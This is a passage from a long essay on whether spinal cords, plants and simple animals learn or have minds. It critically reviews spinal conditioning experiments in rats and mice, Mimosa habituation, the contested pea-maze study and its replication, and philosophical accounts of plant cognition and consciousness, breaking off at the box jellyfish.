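In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (2024), Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues looked for the nerve cells responsible. They used a similar pairing in mice whose lower spinal cords had no input from the brain. According to RIKEN, the Japanese institute where team leader Aya Takeoka works, the mice that received shocks when a hind leg drooped were holding it up after only ten minutes. Their partners, which received the same shocks regardless of the leg's position, did not learn.

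Twenty-four hours later, the researchers swapped the roles. The mice that had learned still kept their legs up, although the shocks no longer depended on leg position. When they instead repeated the original training, normal mice reached the safe position faster than on the first day.

The team then tested six lines of genetically modified mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Disabling certain neurons near the back of the cord, which express the gene *Ptf1a*, prevented the mice from learning to avoid the shocks. Silencing the same neurons during the next day's reversal had no effect. At that stage the mice needed neurons near the front of the cord that express the gene *En1*. Silencing those made the mice behave as if they had never been trained, and exciting them made the mice recover the learned position 80% faster. *Wired to learn and remember* (2024), a press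 release from VIB, a Belgian institute behind the work, compares the two groups to runners in a relay.

This result does not fit well into either of Romanes's two categories. Heredity did not fix the response as the only one possible to the stimulus, because the response depends on what happened the day before. Yet the researchers can abolish the learning or the recall by switching off an identifiable set of cells, and the explanation does not involve choice.

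### What the cord contributes

Some of what the rats retained was outside the spinal cord. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, a 2024 review from Grau's laboratory, describes rats that learned to hold up a leg and kept it up after the researchers removed the part of the cord that the learning had required. Cutting the nerve to the leg before training prevented learning, but cutting it afterwards did not bring the leg down. Training had strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle, and a drug that blocks transmission there ended the response.

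The cord was therefore necessary for acquiring the response, but much less so for maintaining it in the short term. A change in one leg's muscle cannot fully explain the results, because training on one leg also helped rats learn with the other. In the mice, recall a day later depended on neurons in the cord.

The injury itself also helps make the learning possible. In a healthy adult, the chemical GABA restrains the activity of spinal neurons, and cutting the cord weakens this restraint. When Grau's group restored it with a drug, rats with severed cords could not learn to keep the leg up. The review acknowledges that an uninjured adult cord may be relatively fixed, but suggests that the brain, too, may need to relax this restraint before it can learn. This is a reasonable hypothesis about the chemistry, but the experiments on severed cords are still weak evidence about what an intact cord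 does in daily life.

Evidence from healthy people helps somewhat. In *Simultaneous Brain–Cervical Cord fMRI Reveals Intrinsic Spinal Cord Plasticity during Motor Sequence Learning*, Vahdat, Lungu and colleagues (2015) scanned the brain and spinal cord together while people learned sequences of finger movements. Activity in the part of the cord that serves the hand changed with learning, independently of activity in the related movement areas of the brain. This independence was statistical, however, and the cord was not isolated, because the brain was still sending it commands.

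### Does learning show that anything hurts?

Grau and colleagues write that their rats "perceive no pain", because the operation has cut the fibres that carry signals up to the brain. This is a good reason to think the shocks cause no pain that depends on the brain, but it does not rule out pain in the lower cord itself, and neither did the paralysed man's report. RIKEN's account errs in the other direction when it says the cord associates leg position with "an unpleasant feeling", because the researchers measured leg position and had no measure of feeling.

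The yoked control cannot show whether the cord feels the shocks. It isolates the effect of the relation between movement and shock by comparing animals that receive the same shocks in different relations to their own movements. If the shocks caused some experience in the cord, they could have caused it in both groups, and if they caused none in either, the masters could still have learned.

In *Animal pain*, Allen (2004) uses the isolated cord to argue for caution in attributing pain to other animals. If a severed cord can learn from a harmful stimulus, then an animal's response to such a stimulus is not in itself a sign of conscious pain. This argument depends on the premise that the severed cord feels nothing, which Pflüger would have rejected. He might have counted the learning as further evidence of sensation in the cord. If we accept the premise, Romanes's test fails as an indicator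 of consciousness, at least for learning this simple. Animals with brains may still feel pain, but the case for it has to rest on more than this kind of learning.

### Is it cognition?

On the broad reading of "cognition", the spinal cord seems to qualify. Its neurons register where the leg is when a shock begins, and a change in them alters the leg's movements the next day. The 2024 review describes a more surprising ability, which is sensitivity to the timing of shocks. Rats with severed cords could not learn the leg task after 900 shocks at irregular intervals, but they could still learn it after 900 shocks at regular intervals. The result was the same when researchers randomly left out half the regular shocks, as long as the rest kept to the original timing. The review calls this ability "cognitive-like" and traces it to the spinal circuit that produces the rhythm of walking. Someone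 who accepts that explanation could consider the ability less cognitive because of it, or could think the circuit is how this piece of cognition works.

The philosopher Colin Allen, with Grau and Mary Meagher, argued in a 2009 chapter on the lower bounds of cognition that the spinal cord's learning counts as cognitive. *Refining "We need a MotC" 2* (2010), a blog post about whether such debates need a mark of the cognitive, gives the core of their argument. Classical conditioning, in which a stimulus acquires a new effect because another stimulus regularly accompanies it, occurs in the spinal cord. If conditioning is a cognitive process, then some cognition occurs outside the brain. This argument doesn't need a general definition of cognition, but it assumes that one contested process is cognitive. Experiments can show that conditioning occurs in the cord, but not that it is cognitive if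 the parties already agree on how it works and differ over what to call it.

In *Retiring the “Cinderella view”*, Facchin, Viola and Zanin make the different claim that the cord is part of a person's cognitive machinery when it works with the brain, and not merely a cable with a few reflexes. Part of their evidence comes from people with spinal injuries. Uninjured people tend to overestimate how far they can reach, but paraplegic patients do not, even though paraplegia leaves the arms unaffected. People also normally get faster at responding to a repeating sequence of stimuli, even without noticing the pattern, but in another study paraplegic patients did not.

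These results bear on the factual question of whether damage to the cord changes abilities that everyone calls cognitive. They leave open whether the cord carries out part of the cognitive process or supplies something the brain needs to do so. Facchin and colleagues identify cognition by agreed examples, such as memory and learning, and decline to offer a mark of it. This works well enough for a person's judgement of what is within reach, but they admit that it may not help in contested cases. A severed cord that has learned to keep a leg up is one such case, because people disagree about whether its learning is the kind they meant when they agreed on the examples.

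Facchin and colleagues cite two of their opponents, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, for the view that cognition, as a matter of fact, stays inside the skull. According to the blog post, however, Adams and Aizawa have no objection to cognition in the spinal cord.

### A stricter test, or several kinds of learning

Someone who wants to deny that the cord has a mind can also conclude that Romanes set the standard too low. His test explicitly allows for changes to old adjustments, so it would not exclude the rats just because their training only modified an existing reflex. A stricter test would require flexibility. Under B. F. Skinner's standard for "operant" behaviour, an experimenter must be able to train any of a range of responses with any of a range of rewards. Grau and colleagues concede that the cord would probably fail this standard. They cannot choose whether the same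 shock trains a rat's cord to flex the leg or to extend it.

Psychologists have sometimes said that only "associative" learning is true learning. The term usually covers any learning that one event predicts another, or that an action has a certain result, but here it means forming a link where none existed before. According to the 2024 review, hardly any animal learning is so pure. In a standard laboratory example, an animal learns to blink at a tone after the experimenter has repeatedly followed it with a puff of air to the eye. Researchers who look closely usually find that such seemingly neutral signals already had some tendency to produce the response. A test strict enough to exclude the cord on this ground might exclude many intact animals. A test based on what the learning can do would be easier to defend. The hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, supports learning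 that bridges gaps in time and represents the layout of a place, and Grau and Joynes doubt that the cord can integrate information in such ways.

Grau and Joynes would rather classify learning by how it works than decide which kind is genuine. They illustrate this with an experiment in which a rat with a severed spinal cord received a mild shock to one hind leg just before a strong shock to the tail, and a mild shock to the other leg alone. After 30 presentations of each, the rat's tail was slower to withdraw from heat during the leg shock that had been paired with the tail shock than during the other, which meets the usual standard for conditioning.

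But the mild shock had slowed the tail's withdrawal even before training. When presented alone, it gradually lost this effect through habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated harmless stimulus that is not due to fatigue. The paired shock kept its effect, but slowed withdrawal no more than a shock the rat had never had. Pairing had apparently prevented habituation without creating a new link. To check this, the researchers gave five times as many trials and, in another experiment, made the intervals between trials five times as long. Both changes should have strengthened a new link, but the difference between the two legs disappeared.

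Experiments can therefore determine which mechanism a given cord uses. Grau's group suspects that another mechanism explains the leg task, in which the feel of the leg nearing the dangerous position comes to trigger a flexion before the shock arrives. Their classification does not divide these mechanisms into mental and non-mental, and Grau and Joynes note that cognitive neuroscience, which studies "higher mental processes", does not normally include the spinal cord. They chose a broader name for their approach, "neural functionalism", partly to study learning wherever it occurs in a nervous system.

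Such distinctions still matter in more recent work. *Calpains at the Crossroads of Spinal Cord Physiology, Plasticity, and Pathology*, a review from 2025, treats both operant and classical conditioning as established forms of spinal plasticity. Its operant example is training people and animals to strengthen or weaken a spinal reflex for a reward. When the neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw trained monkeys this way, with fruit juice as the reward, the change in the reflex survived a later cut through the cord. The cord had stored the result, but according to the 2024 review, the brain had detected the connection between the reflex and the juice. Lotze's hypothesis about the frog therefore fits these monkeys well, but not Grau's rats, whose training began after their spinal cords were cut.

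Someone who defines the mental by the formation of new associations would have to change their mind about the rats if further experiments showed that the cord can form them. Someone who counts all learning as mental already has enough evidence to include the rats. Neither finding would settle the matter for someone who defines the mental by awareness, because the experiments do not show whether the cord feels anything.

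## Plants: what they do, and what the dispute is about

Someone who restricts the mental to the activity of nervous systems can still count learning in a rat's severed spinal cord as mental, because the cord consists of nerve cells. Plants have no nerve cells. If a pea seedling can learn that one event predicts another, its learning counts as mental under a definition based on learning but not under one based on nervous systems. Experimenters have therefore tried to find out whether plants learn. Scientists and philosophers also disagree about whether words such as "cognition" and "conscious" could apply to a plant, and experiments alone may not end that disagreement.

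### The falling Mimosa

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, folds its leaflets within a second or two when something touches or shakes it. Folding may deter leaf-eating animals, but a folded leaf catches less light, so a plant that folded at every harmless disturbance would lose energy. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) traces the study of learning in this species back to the German botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer, who found that the leaflets respond less after repeated touching.

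When a leaflet stops closing in response to a repeated stimulus, this counts as habituation only if fatigue does not explain it. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier describe an early test in which an experimenter let drops of water fall on a leaflet until it stopped closing, then touched it with a finger. The leaflet closed, so it could still move.

The biologist Monica Gagliano made experiments of this kind famous. In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped 56 potted plants 15 centimetres onto a soft base, 60 times in a session. Some plants started to keep their leaves open after only four to six drops. When the researchers shook the plants instead, the leaves closed again. Plants grown in dim light, which have more to lose by folding, learned faster and retained the change for longer, and some still kept their leaves open when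 dropped 28 days later.

In 2018 Robert Biegler argued in the same journal that this was insufficient evidence for habituation. Gagliano's group replied that the effect was specific to the drop and that their tests had excluded both fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity. But if shaking is a stronger stimulus than falling, fatigue could still explain the result, because a tired leaf might respond to a strong stimulus and not to a weak one. The finger and the water drop raise the same problem. A better test would match the two stimuli in strength and check whether the plant responds again to being dropped after a shake, as habituated animals often do.

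The month-long retention is harder to explain by fatigue, since a tired plant should recover within days. A lasting change in the leaf joints could explain it, but only if the plants had also become slower to fold when disturbed in other ways. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, cites a 2017 study that instead suggested sensitisation, in which repeating a stimulus strengthens the response.

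If Mimosa does habituate, it passes Romanes's test for mind, which requires only that an organism learn. This might not have troubled Romanes, who saw the beginnings of choice even in the Venus flytrap. But habituation is about the simplest kind of learning, and the more ambitious claim is that plants can learn associations.

### Peas in a maze

In *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues adapted Pavlov's experiments with dogs to pea seedlings. Blue light, which the seedlings naturally grow towards, replaced the food, and a breeze from a small fan replaced the sound that announced it. Each seedling grew in darkness at the base of a Y-shaped pipe and had three training sessions a day for three days. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes, and the light came on 60 minutes after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The fan and the light were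 always in the same arm of the pipe for one group and always in opposite arms for the other. The researchers varied which arm had the light, so the fan was the only reliable clue to where the light would appear.

By the fourth day the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed as controls, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last shone. The other 26 had the fan without the light, placed so that a seedling that had learned the association would grow into the arm that had *not* been lit last. In the same-arm group 62% did so, and in the opposite-arm group 69% did. Gagliano and colleagues called this the first unequivocal evidence of associative learning in plants, and proposed that all organisms share the ability.

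The comparison with the controls shows that the fan affected the seedlings' growth, but it is much weaker evidence that they had learned what the fan signalled. The percentages correspond to 17 of the 26 seedlings. If the fan had merely disrupted their growth towards the last light, so that each seedling took an arm at random, 17 or more would still have grown the predicted way about one time in twelve. A second experiment, with 83 seedlings, somewhat supports the learning interpretation, because most of the seedlings trained and tested during their "daytime" again grew towards the fan. Seedlings trained at other points in their daily cycle did not.

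Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the first experiment with more plants. An observer not otherwise involved scored the plants without knowing how Markel had trained each one. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan and the training had no effect.

| | Gagliano and colleagues, first experiment | Markel |
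|---|---|---|
| Seedlings in the main comparison | 45 | 203 |
| Who scored them | One of the two experimenters | An independent observer |
| Variety of pea | Massey Gem | Green Arrow |
| Growth of undisturbed controls | All towards the last light | Only slightly more often towards the last light |
| Test plants against controls, fan and light in the same arm | *p* = 0.0027 | *p* = 0.335 |
| Test plants against controls, fan and light in opposite arms | *p* = 0.0017 | *p* = 0.387 |

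Markel also had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly to face the choice on the right day.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that the replication could not have detected learning. Pavlov's dogs always salivated at food, but light did not reliably direct the growth of Markel's seedlings, so there was no dependable response that they could learn to make to the fan. Gagliano's team suspected that light had leaked between the mazes, which stood closer together in Markel's small growth chamber than in their dark room.

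Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, conceded that the unreliable response had made learning harder to detect, but doubted that stray light was the cause. All the lamps came on at the same times, and each seedling got most of its light from the lamp in its own maze. Markel found the perfect response in the original experiment more surprising. Most experiments on growth towards light use several hours of light from one side. These seedlings got an hour at a time, largely from above, and in earlier sessions the light had come from the other arm. In seedlings of another species, thale cress, bending has barely begun after an hour.

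A test in which the light hardly affects how the plants grow cannot show that peas are unable to learn, and Markel did not claim that it could. It also cannot show whether a fan disrupts growth towards the light. Markel found no significant effect of the fan on seedlings that had no experience of it, but seedlings like these were already growing more or less at random. The original result, however, depends on a baseline of 19 controls out of 19, and the replication gives a reason to doubt that this baseline is typical of peas. Until another laboratory reproduces both the baseline and the effect of the fan, the original result is interesting but unconfirmed.

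The 2025 paper *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* presents its findings as confirmation that plants form associations. The researchers exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and drought together in a single training period. Five days later, one stimulus alone produced the pattern of gene activity that the other normally produces. The study does not replicate the maze experiment, because it measured gene activity rather than the direction of growth.

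### Does Mimosa count the days?

The most striking recent claim is about counting. For *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) sowed five Mimosa seeds in each of 18 cups and later moved the young plants into a dark tent. Lamps came on for twelve hours on each of two successive days and stayed off on the third. The researchers repeated this cycle for 74 days, photographed the plants every 20 seconds, and measured movement by the change between successive pictures.

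They were most interested in the hours between midnight and six in the morning, when it was always dark. In the early cycles the plants moved more in these hours if a dark day was coming. Later they moved less. Averaged over the whole phase, the movement score was 0.84 before dark days, against 0.89 and 0.90 before the two kinds of lit day. Vishton and Bartosh fitted the change with the curve

difference = 0.10 × log(*c*) − 0.18,

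where *c* is the number of the three-day cycle and the difference is the average score before lit days minus the score before dark days. With natural logarithms, the curve crosses zero at about the sixth cycle and then rises more and more slowly, as learning curves in animals often do.

The plants might have been tracking a 72-hour period instead of counting. Vishton and Bartosh therefore shortened each "day" to 20 hours, which would have put a 72-hour rhythm out of step with the lamps. Movement before dark days was still lower on average from the first cycle on, at 0.78 compared with 0.83 and 0.86. But there were only six usable cycles, and the statistical test of those hours alone found no significant difference between the kinds of day.

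In a third phase, Vishton and Bartosh picked a new day length between 10 and 32 hours for each cycle. The plants kept to the pattern only when the day lasted between 12 and 24 hours, and the difference reversed at other lengths. They suggest that short periods of light do not register and that the plants forget long cycles. They acknowledge that they noticed this range only after seeing the results.

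A simpler explanation than counting is that the plants may have moved less at night after storing more energy from recent light. They had always had 24 hours of light in the 48 hours before a dark day began, but only 12 in the 48 hours before either kind of lit day. This would produce the same difference without the plants registering how many times the lamps had come on. Plants responding this way would also adapt at once to 20-hour days, because they would still have had twice as much light before a dark day as before a lit one.

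Vishton and Bartosh objected that fatigue or stimulation building up over two lit days would not explain why the pattern took weeks to appear. This is a fair objection, but the plants were also growing and ageing during those weeks. The study had no second group living under ordinary days and nights, so it cannot separate the effects of experience from those of age. It also measured all the plants together, so one vigorous plant could in principle have produced the whole effect. Vishton and Bartosh ask for replication with more controls and do not claim to have established that plants count.

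The Venus flytrap shows how a plant can respond to the number of touches without doing anything much like counting. Lee's *What is cognitive about 'plant cognition'?* gives an electrical explanation. A first touch on one of the trap's sensitive hairs leaves a charge that lasts up to 20 seconds, and a second touch within that time takes the charge over a threshold and closes the trap. People can describe this as remembering one touch and counting to two, but they can also describe it completely without mentioning memory or counting.

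In a review titled *Plant cognition after Darwin*, Pecere (2026) finds that scientists are still divided. A substantial part of the community rejects claims of plant cognition, both for lack of evidence and because plants have no nervous system. In another review, *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, Rosciglione (2026) accepts that plants combine many signals and retain effects of past conditions, but urges caution about claims that they learn by association as animals do. She also points out that a lasting effect need not be learning. Some species flower only after a cold spell, so their tissues must keep some trace of the winter, but few people would say that the plants had learned that winter was over.

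Mimosa probably habituates, though the experiments could be better controlled. Associative learning in peas is unproven. The evidence for counting in Mimosa comes from one group of plants in one tent.

### "Plant neurobiology"

The argument over words is much older than these experiments. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis wrote that the tip of a root acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals", because it receives impressions and directs the movement of neighbouring parts. Pecere notes that they also saw the weakness in the comparison, since they added that plants have no nerves. Almost a century earlier, the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt had declined to say whether plants are sentient, calling this "a purely subjective question" for which nobody had a sure criterion.

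In 2006, six plant scientists, including Eric Brenner, Stefano Mancuso and František Baluška, revived the comparison in *Trends in Plant Science*. They proposed a field called "plant neurobiology" to study how plants process information about their surroundings. They pointed to electrical signals that travel through plants, to substances in plants that act as neurotransmitters in animals, and to the hormone auxin, which carries signals between cells.

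The following year, 36 plant scientists objected in a letter to the same journal. They agreed that plant cells produce action potentials, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells also use, that plants contain substances resembling neurotransmitters, and that plants send signals over long distances. But they denied that plants have neurons, synapses or a brain, and they thought the new name rested on superficial analogies and would add nothing to the understanding of plants.

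This dispute was mostly about words. Both sides could have described the same electrical pulse in the same terms, and no proponent thought that botanists had overlooked a brain inside the root. They did disagree about some facts. A few proponents thought that auxin passes between cells much as a neurotransmitter crosses a synapse, and the critics doubted it. Experiments on auxin can settle that question, but not whether a field that studies signals in plants should have "neuro" in its name.

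The choice of name still mattered. The botanist Anthony Trewavas defended "plant neurobiology" as a useful metaphor, and a metaphor can lead researchers to look for things they would otherwise ignore. It can also mislead people who take it literally, which was much of what worried the critics.

### Taiz and the need for a brain

In 2019 the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and seven colleagues shifted the argument from neurons to consciousness, writing in *Trends in Plant Science* that plants neither have nor need consciousness. According to Mongabay's *Are plants conscious* (2019), they questioned whether the Mimosa and pea experiments were sound and held that consciousness requires a structurally complex brain, which plants lack. They relied on work by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who had concluded that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have brains complex enough. They added that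 mental faculties use a great deal of energy and that they had seen no evidence that plants need them to survive or reproduce. Gagliano replied that scientists cannot uncritically apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants.

The doubts about the experiments are reasonable, but they matter less to this question than the publicity around plant learning might suggest. As Markel points out, learning does not imply experience, whether in peas or in a rat's severed spinal cord. Even if Gagliano is right that peas learned to associate the fan with the light, that would not show that they are conscious.

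Taiz's argument depends on the premise that nothing without a complex brain is conscious. The best evidence for this is the kind Huxley used, the loss of consciousness after some brain injuries. It is much weaker evidence about a creature that has never had a brain and does everything by other means. But Gagliano's reply leaves her without a criterion of her own. If what researchers know about animals is no guide to plants, then similarities between plants and animals can't be evidence that plants are conscious. Proponents of plant consciousness have usually appealed to those similarities.

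### A conjecture or a profile

The philosopher David Colaço thinks that many critics of plant cognition have misunderstood the claims they are criticising. The critics usually start from an account of cognition and show that plants do not fit it. Fred Adams, for instance, denies that plants and bacteria have cognition because they do not process meaning. But Colaço thinks many proponents are using plants to test a hypothesis about what cognition might turn out to be, rather than reporting what the word already means. According to one such hypothesis, "basal cognition", learning and goal-directed activity are continuous with the ways single cells regulate themselves.

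On this account, a broad concept of cognition succeeds if it leads researchers to find new and important similarities among the things it groups together. If they look and find none, they should change the concept or give it up. Colaço compares this with Camillo Golgi's theory that the nervous system is one continuous network. The theory was wrong, but anatomists learned a great deal about how nerve cells connect by testing it. Studying cognition in plants could likewise be worthwhile even if researchers end up denying that plants have any.

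Colaço's main example is anaesthesia. Anaesthetics that immobilise animals also immobilise plants, and nobody fully understands why such different chemicals have the same effect. Comparing plants with animals might help to explain it, but the explanation may not tell us anything about cognition. If anaesthetics act on membranes that nearly all cells have, the similarity would be new and important, but it would support a claim about cells just as well as one about minds. His test needs a way to distinguish similarities that support using the word "cognition" for plants from those that merely show that plants and animals are related.

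The account also fits some proponents better than others. Baluška, Mancuso and others wrote, in a paper Pecere quotes, that plants "possess a *sensory-based cognition*", and Gagliano and colleagues called associative learning an essential component of plant behaviour. These are assertions, and critics are entitled to ask for evidence that they are true.

Lee has a similar frustration but would rather set aside the question of whether plants have cognition. People who think that cognition requires internal representations deny it to plants. Many of those who think it is an organism's active regulation of its interactions with its surroundings attribute it to plants. Each side can accuse the other of assuming what it needs to prove. Lee proposes to list the capacities that people associate with cognition, such as memory, anticipation and decision-making, and the mechanisms behind them, and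 then ask how far plants resemble animals in each.

The resemblance is closer in some features than in others. Tree mallow leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days without sunlight. The roots of velvetleaf, a common weed, spread widely when the plant grows alone, but when it has a competitor, their spread depends on where the nutrients are. But plants have no central organ of control, and they do by growing much of what animals do by moving. Lee compares the question with the old one about whether viruses are alive. A biologist who decided that they were not would still want to find out which features of living things they have.

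The pea experiment illustrates what he means. Even if everyone agreed that cognition requires representations and that plants have none, it would still be an open question whether a pea seedling can come to grow towards a breeze because the breeze has predicted light.

Lee admits that his approach does not explain what makes a feature "cognitive". He takes his list of features from what scientists already study under that name. This does not affect whether peas learn, because the answer does not depend on what else is on the list. It matters more when someone uses the completed profile to call plants nearly cognitive or hardly cognitive, since a list with more kinds of growth and fewer kinds of movement would favour plants. A profile of abilities also would not show whether a plant feels anything unless we already knew which abilities require feeling.

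### Maher and the silver bird

In *The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness*, Maher thinks that there is not yet a fact of the matter about whether plants are conscious. On his view, the rules that govern the word "conscious" do not settle whether it applies to plants, so plants are currently neither in its extension nor outside it. Most people assume instead that plants either are conscious or are not, even if nobody can tell which.

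He takes the idea from the American philosopher Mark Wilson, who imagined a community of Druids living on a remote island and speaking an old form of English. The islanders have never seen an aeroplane, and when a B-29 bomber flies over, they call it a great silver bird. They still call aeroplanes birds after learning modern biology, and adopt another word for the class that includes chickens. In Wilson's second version, the islanders first come across the bomber on the ground in the jungle, where its crew are using it as a shelter, and they call it a great silver house. From then on they say that some houses fly, and that aeroplanes are not birds.

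In both stories the islanders speak just as they did before, and their new use of "bird" is consistent with everything they had said until then. It is therefore hard to believe that the word already applied to the bomber, or already failed to apply, before they saw it, because the islanders in one of the stories would then be misusing their own word. The bomber is a kind of thing they had never had to classify, so the case differs from the vagueness of "bald", where the difficulty is with borderline cases.

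Wilson thinks real words are often like this. In 1600 nobody knew that a spring balance and a beam balance would give different results on the moon, so people who said something weighed two pounds had no reason to decide whether they meant how much matter it contained or how hard the earth pulled on it. He compares words with measuring instruments. A thermometer in direct sunlight responds to radiation from nearby surfaces as well as to air temperature, so it measures air temperature only under certain conditions. Similarly, a word may reliably pick out one property only among the things people have used it for so far.

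Maher suggests that people have used "conscious" for things sufficiently like human beings, in which several properties occur together. In plants these properties come apart. He gives three examples of what the extension might turn out to be, each based on a current view of consciousness:

- Everything with a working central nervous system and brain, in line with Taiz. This excludes plants.
- Every living thing capable of unlimited associative learning, a criterion from the biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg. Such a creature can learn the value of a new combination of features, or of a new series of actions, and use what it has learned as a basis for further learning. Nobody has shown that a plant can do this, and the disputed pea experiment would not show it even if it were sound.
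- Everything that adapts to its surroundings and continually produces and maintains itself, a view that Maher draws from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. This includes plants.

Maher gives two reasons to think that the word is indeterminate between sets like these. One is its history. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes explained that people are "conscious" of a fact when they know it together, as witnesses do. By 1727 writers were using "consciousness" for a person's knowledge of his own thoughts, for simple sensation, and even for the power to start moving. In the nineteenth century Huxley and Romanes disagreed about how far down the scale of life the word could apply. The other is that competent speakers still disagree about whether the word applies to plants, and about what would justify including or excluding them.

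### Does disagreement show only ignorance?

People have used "conscious" in several senses, but this history is weak evidence that any one of those senses is indeterminate. Hobbes used the word for what people know in common, and we learn nothing about plants from the fact that another sense replaced his. Maher says he does not mean this kind of ambiguity. He holds that the word would be indeterminate for plants even if everyone used it only for experience. The disagreement between Huxley and Romanes is more relevant, but relying on it makes the historical argument an older instance of the argument from disagreement.

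Disagreement may only show that some people are right, others are wrong, and nobody has enough evidence to tell which. People disagreed about whether Mars had canals, but that did not make the word "canal" indeterminate. Maher, following Wilson, answers that this objection treats speakers as perfect detectors, whose past use of a word has already settled whether it applies to any object in any circumstances. Our behaviour so far does not predict what we should say about plants, just as the islanders' earlier behaviour did not predict what they would call the bomber.

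Maher gives a similar answer to the claim that consciousness is a natural kind. On that view, people fixed the reference of "water" by pointing to samples, and the word applied to whatever had the same underlying nature, long before anyone knew it was H₂O. Examples of human experience might fix the reference of "conscious" in the same way. Maher agrees that the world limits what "conscious" can apply to, but doubts that its early uses picked out a single property. He may well be right, because if having a brain, learning and self-maintenance all contribute to human consciousness, the human examples alone may not determine which of them a plant would need to share.

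Even so, plants differ from the bomber. The islanders can find out everything about the bomber, including its engines, metal skin and crew, and still have to decide what to call it. No further discovery would show that one group had been wrong. But someone who knew all about a pea's cells and growth might still wonder whether it feels anything when a caterpillar eats it, and this looks like a question about the pea rather than about what to call it.

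Suppose one community first sees plants in speeded-up film, searching for supports and turning towards the light, and calls them conscious. Another knows them mainly as timber and doesn't call them conscious. On Wilson's account, both might be extending the word properly. But if cutting a plant hurts it, the second community is mistaken about the plant, which feels the pain however that community uses the word. Maher could reply that "hurts", like "conscious", is indeterminate for plants. He would then need to explain why there could be no fact about whether the plant feels something, and the disagreement among botanists doesn't explain that.

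His three candidate extensions are open to a similar objection. Taiz, Jablonka and Ginsburg were proposing what a creature needs in order to have experience, or how to recognise one that has it. They can disagree about this while using "conscious" for the same thing, as two doctors can disagree about the cause of a fever. Treating their theories as rival extensions assumes that there is no single fact about experience for the theories to get right or wrong.

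Maher's explanation of why the word is indeterminate also makes his view harder to distinguish from a claim of mere ignorance. He says that we rely on correlations between consciousness and other features when we apply the word to animals, that we know only some of these correlations, and that plants differ from animals in many of the features we know about. Someone who thinks we are merely ignorant could accept all of this. The difference would show only if we knew all the correlations and still had to decide whether to include plants. Maher expects that we would still have to decide. He concludes that we should stop asking which things the word already covers and work out how to extend it. In his example, Gagliano's group had to treat growth as a kind of behaviour before they could test peas for learning. He cites their result as good evidence that plants learn by association, without mentioning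 Markel's failure to reproduce it. But his point about growth does not depend on the result, because the group had to treat growth as behaviour whichever way the peas grew.

The argument is much more persuasive for "cognition", and for "mental" in its broad sense, than for "conscious". Two botanists can agree about the charge that a touch leaves in a Venus flytrap, how long it lasts and what closes the trap, and still disagree about whether the trap remembers the touch. Neither need be missing any fact about the plant. Like the islanders, they learned the word, in this case "remember", from other cases, and those may not settle whether it applies here.

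## A jellyfish and a slime mould: do neurons make the difference?

One way to settle whether a Venus flytrap remembers a touch is to call something mental if and only if a nervous system does it. The flytrap has no nerve cells, so under this rule it remembers nothing. Anyone who adopts the rule has to justify drawing the line at nerve cells, and decide what to say about animals with very few of them and organisms that learn without any.

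### Huxley's argument from analogy

In 1879, while arguing that dogs and apes have minds, Huxley offered a reason to tie consciousness to a nervous system. Their eyes, nerves and brains match ours down to the microscopic details, he argued. Cutting a nerve causes the same loss of feeling in them as in us, and pressure on the brain or a narcotic removes the signs of intelligence in both. So any reason to think that changes in a human brain produce consciousness applies equally to a dog's brain. He thought it would be a quibble to reject this inference just because it goes beyond direct proof. He then extended the analogy to simpler creatures, and wrote that where there is no distinct nervous system, "we have no right to look for its product, consciousness".

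This argument is about consciousness, and it doesn't extend to every animal with nerve cells. Huxley added that analogy gives no support for consciousness in an animal whose nervous system is no more developed than our spinal cord and the base of our brain. By that standard, analogy supports consciousness in a jellyfish no more than in a plant. In *The Crayfish*, a book of the same year, he even called it "quite an open question" whether a crayfish has a mind, though it has a brain and twelve more clusters of nerve cells behind it. He thought the question insoluble, because only being a crayfish could settle it. Huxley therefore treated a nervous system as necessary for any evidence of consciousness, but far from sufficient.

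The argument is also about what we have grounds to believe. Losing the analogy removes one reason to think an organism conscious without giving us a reason to think it isn't. If Crusoe had found no footprint, he could not have concluded that the island was empty. Huxley's word "product" implies the stronger claim that only nervous systems produce consciousness, which is the claim people dispute when they argue about plants.

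The rule is attractive mainly because it is easy to check. An anatomist with a microscope can find out whether an organism has nerve cells, and nobody in the quarrel over "plant neurobiology" claimed to have found any in a root. Tests of learning take weeks and may not replicate, as happened with the pea experiment, and nobody can observe experience from outside. But the rule is useful only if organisms with nerve cells differ from those without them in some further way.

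### Twelve jellyfish in a striped tank

The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is about the size of a fingernail and hunts tiny crustaceans among mangrove roots. Its skin is one cell thick, and a collision with a rough root can injure it. It has no central brain. Four knobs called rhopalia hang from its bell, each with six eyes and about 1,000 neurons. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* describes how signals from the rhopalia travel to a nerve ring and on to the bell, which contracts later on the side facing an obstacle, so that the animal turns away.

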